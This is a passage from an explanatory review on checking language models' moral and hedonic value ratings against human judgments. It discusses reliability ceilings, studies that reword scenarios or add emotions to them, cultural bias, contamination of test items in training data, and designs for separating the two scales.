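Averaging over people also raises correlations, because it removes the differences between individuals. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.3 70B predicted answers to 36 questions about family values from a survey in 32 countries. Its estimates of each country's average answers correlated with the real averages at .50. Its predictions of individuals' answers, based on each person's age, sex, education and other details, correlated with their real answers at .28.

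### The ceiling set by noise

Unreliable ratings have the opposite effect and make a scale look worse than it is. As long as the errors are random and unrelated, the highest correlation to expect is

ceiling = √(reliability of the human ratings × reliability of the model's scores)

Reliability is the correlation between two independent measurements of the same items. Suppose a moral scale and a hedonic scale give these invented results:

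| | Moral scale | Hedonic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of human ratings | .96 | .64 |
| Reliability of model's scores | .90 | .81 |
| Ceiling | .93 | .72 |
| Observed correlation | .70 | .60 |
| Observed correlation / ceiling | .75 | .83 |

The moral scale has the higher correlation with human ratings, but the hedonic scale comes closer to the ceiling set by the reliability of its ratings. A researcher who didn't know the reliabilities might wrongly conclude that the model represents morality more accurately than pleasantness.

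Researchers can measure the reliability of human ratings by splitting the raters into halves, as Grand and colleagues did, and adjusting for the smaller groups. A projection needs a different method, because a given direction always assigns the same score to the same sentence. For a projection, they can build the direction twice, from separate sets of example sentences, and correlate the resulting scores.

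Averages of many ratings are usually very reliable, even if individual raters often disagree. If r is the reliability of one rater, the average of k raters has a reliability of

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In *Value Entanglement*, about 41 people rated the grammar of each sentence, and agreement among individual raters was .66. If .66 is the reliability of one rater, the average rating for a sentence has a reliability of about .99. Noise in the human ratings therefore can't explain why several models' grammar ratings correlated with people's at only .7 or .8.

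High reliability doesn't guarantee that people rated the right thing. If all the raters respond to a sentence's grim tone instead of how the person in it feels, their average ratings will be very stable but won't measure hedonic value.

### Changing a few words

A better test than a wide range of acts is to change a few words that matter and see whether the ratings move. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, did this with 30 of the scenarios. They randomly assigned 374 people in the United States to rate either the original or the reworded versions from −4 to 4. Four models rated both. These are some of the average ratings before and after the change:

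| Original → reworded | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame → shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Closing the elevator door on an elderly neighbour → mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
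| Helping a man in a wheelchair across → into a busy intersection | 3.32 → 1.76 | 3.76 → 3.60 |

When the scenarios were reworded, people's ratings changed by 2.20 points on average. The change was 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama 3.1 70B and 1.25 for Centaur, a version of that Llama model further trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments. The models' ratings correlated with people's at .97 to .99 for the original scenarios, but only at about .5 to .6 for the reworded ones.

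Schröder and colleagues argue that models generalise to text with similar wording rather than similar meaning. The reworded items about the prisoners and the beard are strong examples because both make sense. The instructions told both people and models that surprising words were not mistakes, so the models are less likely to have read "shave" as a typing error.

People also seem to have struggled with some items. They gave a positive average rating to helping a man in a wheelchair into a busy intersection, perhaps because many of them read "into" as "across". Another item, about taking a shortcut on a marathon course, was reworded to running the course in order to win. There is nothing wrong with doing that, but it averaged only 1.22, with a standard deviation of 2.68.

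Dillion and colleagues (2026) reply that confusing items explain much of the result. People rated Schröder's reworded scenarios as more confusing than the originals (2.70 against 1.45) and disagreed more about them. The models' errors were 1.08 points larger on the reworded scenarios. Controlling for confusion and disagreement reduced this gap to 0.44 points, which was no longer significant. But with only 30 pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.21 to 1.08, so a substantial gap remains possible. Controlling for disagreement may also hide a weakness in the models, since people often disagree about items that are hard to judge.

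The same paper includes a retest with 72 of the original scenarios and 72 clearer rewordings that vary harm, help, intention and the victim's vulnerability. Four models' ratings of the new versions correlated at .89 to .95 with those of 727 Americans. This is good evidence that the models can judge unfamiliar acts, but weaker evidence that their ratings respond to small changes, because a model whose ratings didn't respond could still get a high correlation if most acts stayed on the same side of the scale. Comparing the size of the shifts in ratings, as Schröder and colleagues did, would be a more direct test.

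The retest also confirms that the model with the highest correlation can be less accurate than another. GPT-5 had the highest correlation across all 144 scenarios (.97), but its mean squared error was 1.00, compared with 0.57 for the much smaller Qwen3-32B. GPT-5's typical error was therefore about one point, whereas the average ratings from two random halves of the human raters differed by only 0.23 points. GPT-5, from August 2025, was the newest model in either study, so neither study covers the models of 2026.

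### Adding a feeling to the same act

Rewording can also leave the act alone and change how the person feels about it. For *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) took 4,678 situations from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-5.1 added one positive and one negative emotion to each, as in "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy" and the same sentence with "remorse". Seven models rated how acceptable each version was, from 1 to 7, and four people rated 100 of the situations. These are the average changes from the original version:

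| Rater | Positive emotion | Negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | +1.21 | −1.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.92 | −0.52 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 |
| Qwen3 30B | +0.64 | +0.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.47 | −0.45 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Four people | +0.20 | +0.25 |

The experiment bears on hedonic value because it varies how pleasant the act is for the person doing it. In the most sensitive models, moral ratings rose with pleasant feelings and fell with unpleasant ones. But remorse, though unpleasant, generally raised the models' ratings, as it did all four people's, so the models were not just adding pleasantness to morality. A feeling can also be a legitimate reason to judge someone differently, since remorse suggests that the person knows the act was wrong.

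Four people are too few to establish Saim and Jiang's conclusion that people do not show the systematic shifts found in models. The four people's average shifts for negative emotions were −0.26, 0.31, 0.08 and 0.85. If they are treated as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the average person's shift is about −0.50 to 0.99, which includes the shifts of five of the seven models. For positive emotions, the interval is about −0.17 to 0.57, and the shifts of four models are above it. The evidence that models differ from people is therefore strongest for the models that reacted most to positive emotions. Having the same four people rate thousands more situations would make the estimates for those four more precise but add little evidence about people in general.

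The prompt may also have enlarged the models' shifts, because it presented all three versions together and instructed the models to consider how much the emotions changed the acceptability. GPT-5.1 chose the emotions to create a strong moral contrast, so they are not typical of the feelings people mention.

A second test used claims from ETHICS that people had already labelled reasonable or unreasonable, so it doesn't depend on the four annotators. One example is expecting a boyfriend to pay for dinner "because it's our anniversary" or "because I cheated on him". Adding a negative emotion made Llama 3.1 8B reverse the order of the reasonable and unreasonable claims in 20% of the groups, compared with 3% for GPT-5.1. These reversals are clearer errors than the shifts, because the same emotion accompanied both kinds of claim.

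### Whose ratings count

The raters in Schröder's study and the 2026 retest lived in the United States, and those in *Value Entanglement* were native English speakers. A scale that matches their ratings may match other people's less well. In 2023, Dillion and colleagues warned that language models are likely to be most accurate about Western English speakers, and that even within the United States most models represent people over 65 and highly religious people poorly.

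Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, compared models' estimates of moral norms in 48 countries with survey answers from 90,802 people. The models predicted how the average person in each country would answer questions about six moral concerns, including care, loyalty and purity (Dolan, 2026, *Scientists tested AI’s moral compass*). They overestimated moral concern in Western countries such as Canada and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The bias remained in a test that used local-language prompts and new data from nine countries.

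The main survey was online, so its participants may be more educated and globally connected than their compatriots. The family-values survey in the 2026 paper by Dillion and colleagues used national probability samples, and its results show a less clear divide between countries. GPT-4.1's errors were largest for Denmark, Taiwan, France, Greece and Japan, while Llama 3.3 70B did best on India and South Africa. But family values are only one part of morality, and both studies tested models' estimates of other people's views, which can differ from a model's own moral scale.

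*Moral Association Graph* comes closer to testing the scales themselves. It compares norms inferred from word vectors and BERT embeddings with answers to the World Values Survey, and reports that these methods perform worse on Dutch and Spanish data. A direction that works in English therefore needs to be checked in each other language with raters who speak it.

An average also hides disagreement among people from the same country. In Schröder's data, campaigning to release rightfully convicted prisoners had an average rating of −1.35 and a standard deviation of 2.93. Spreading a false rumour that a colleague used to be a teacher had a similar average, −1.85, but a standard deviation of only 1.85. People disagreed much more about the campaign, perhaps because some raters object to prison itself. A moral projection would represent both acts as moderately wrong.

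Models have some information about how much people disagree. When Dillion and colleagues asked GPT-5 to estimate the standard deviation of people's answers, its estimates correlated with the actual values at .53. Asking directly for the spread or for the share of people choosing each answer generally worked better than asking the same moral question 500 times and treating the answers as if they came from 500 people. A single moral direction doesn't represent how contested an act is, so researchers would need to look for a separate direction that does.

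### Familiar items and circular standards

A model can also match human ratings because its training data included the test. All 464 scenarios come from published papers, some of which also publish the ratings. In 2023, Dillion and colleagues checked whether GPT had memorised scenarios. *How are those AI participants doing anyway* describes the method, which gives GPT the beginning of a scenario and compares its completion with the real text. This can detect a memorised sentence, but a model might still have learned from a paraphrase or a discussion of the results.

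New items are a better safeguard against familiarity. In the 2026 retest, correlations were somewhat lower for the new scenarios than for the old ones, but the average error was only 0.08 points larger, and the difference was not significant. Familiarity therefore probably explains little of the match with human ratings. It could still matter for other datasets, and a researcher who tests a 2026 model on ETHICS should assume that the model's training data included at least some of the dataset.

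Using one model's ratings to check another's creates a different problem, because both models may make the same errors. Suppose the ratings from models A and B each correlate with human valence ratings at .8. If the models' errors were unrelated, their ratings would correlate at .8 × .8 = .64. But if both models confuse unpleasant events with immoral ones, the correlation might be .9. Using B as the standard would then make A look more accurate than it is.

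This is a concern for Claude's valence ratings in *Value Entanglement*. Model-written test sentences carry a similar risk. Saim and Jiang tested GPT-5.1 on variants it had written, so its small shifts are harder to compare with those of the other models. Having people rate a random subset of the items would at least show how far the model's ratings differ from human ratings.

### Testing both scales on the same acts

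Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, who surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models, object that evaluations mainly check whether models match human judgments on carefully chosen scenarios. For a moral and a hedonic scale, a better check would measure how strongly each one follows both kinds of human ratings. With all the variables standardised, the researcher can fit

moral projection = a × moral rating + b × hedonic rating + error

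For a good moral scale, a should be large and b should be close to zero. The hedonic projection should show the opposite pattern. Suppose the two human ratings correlate at .5, and the moral projection correlates at .6 with the moral ratings and .5 with the hedonic ones. Then

a = (.6 − .5 × .5) / (1 − .5²) ≈ .47

b = (.5 − .5 × .6) / (1 − .5²) ≈ .27

The moral scale therefore follows pleasantness more than the correlation between people's moral and pleasantness ratings can explain. This conclusion requires both sets of ratings to be reliable, because noise in the moral ratings would inflate b even for a purely moral scale.

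Pairs of sentences can test, without relying on correlations, whether the projections distinguish moral from hedonic value. In one pair, someone returns a lost wallet and gets either a hug or verbal abuse, which changes how pleasant the experience is but not how right the act was. In another, someone feels equally pleased after either returning the wallet or keeping it. The hedonic projection should change only in the first pair, and the moral projection only in the second. After using anchor items to put the projections on the human scale, the researcher can compare the size of each change with the change in people's ratings.

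Mildly good and mildly bad acts should make up much of the test, and they need more raters than extreme acts. In the 2026 retest, the ratings of a scenario had an average standard deviation of about 1.4. With 40 people rating each of two acts, the difference between the averages has a standard error of

1.4 × √(2/40) ≈ 0.31

Two acts half a point apart would be hard to rank with confidence using only a few raters per act. With 200 people per act, the standard error falls to 0.14, which is small enough to tell them apart.

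Researchers can also check the hedonic scale against people's reports of how pleasant an event is while it is happening, a check that has no equivalent for the moral scale. For example, they could compare the model's score for a dental procedure with reports from patients during the procedure, as well as with guesses from people who are only reading about it.
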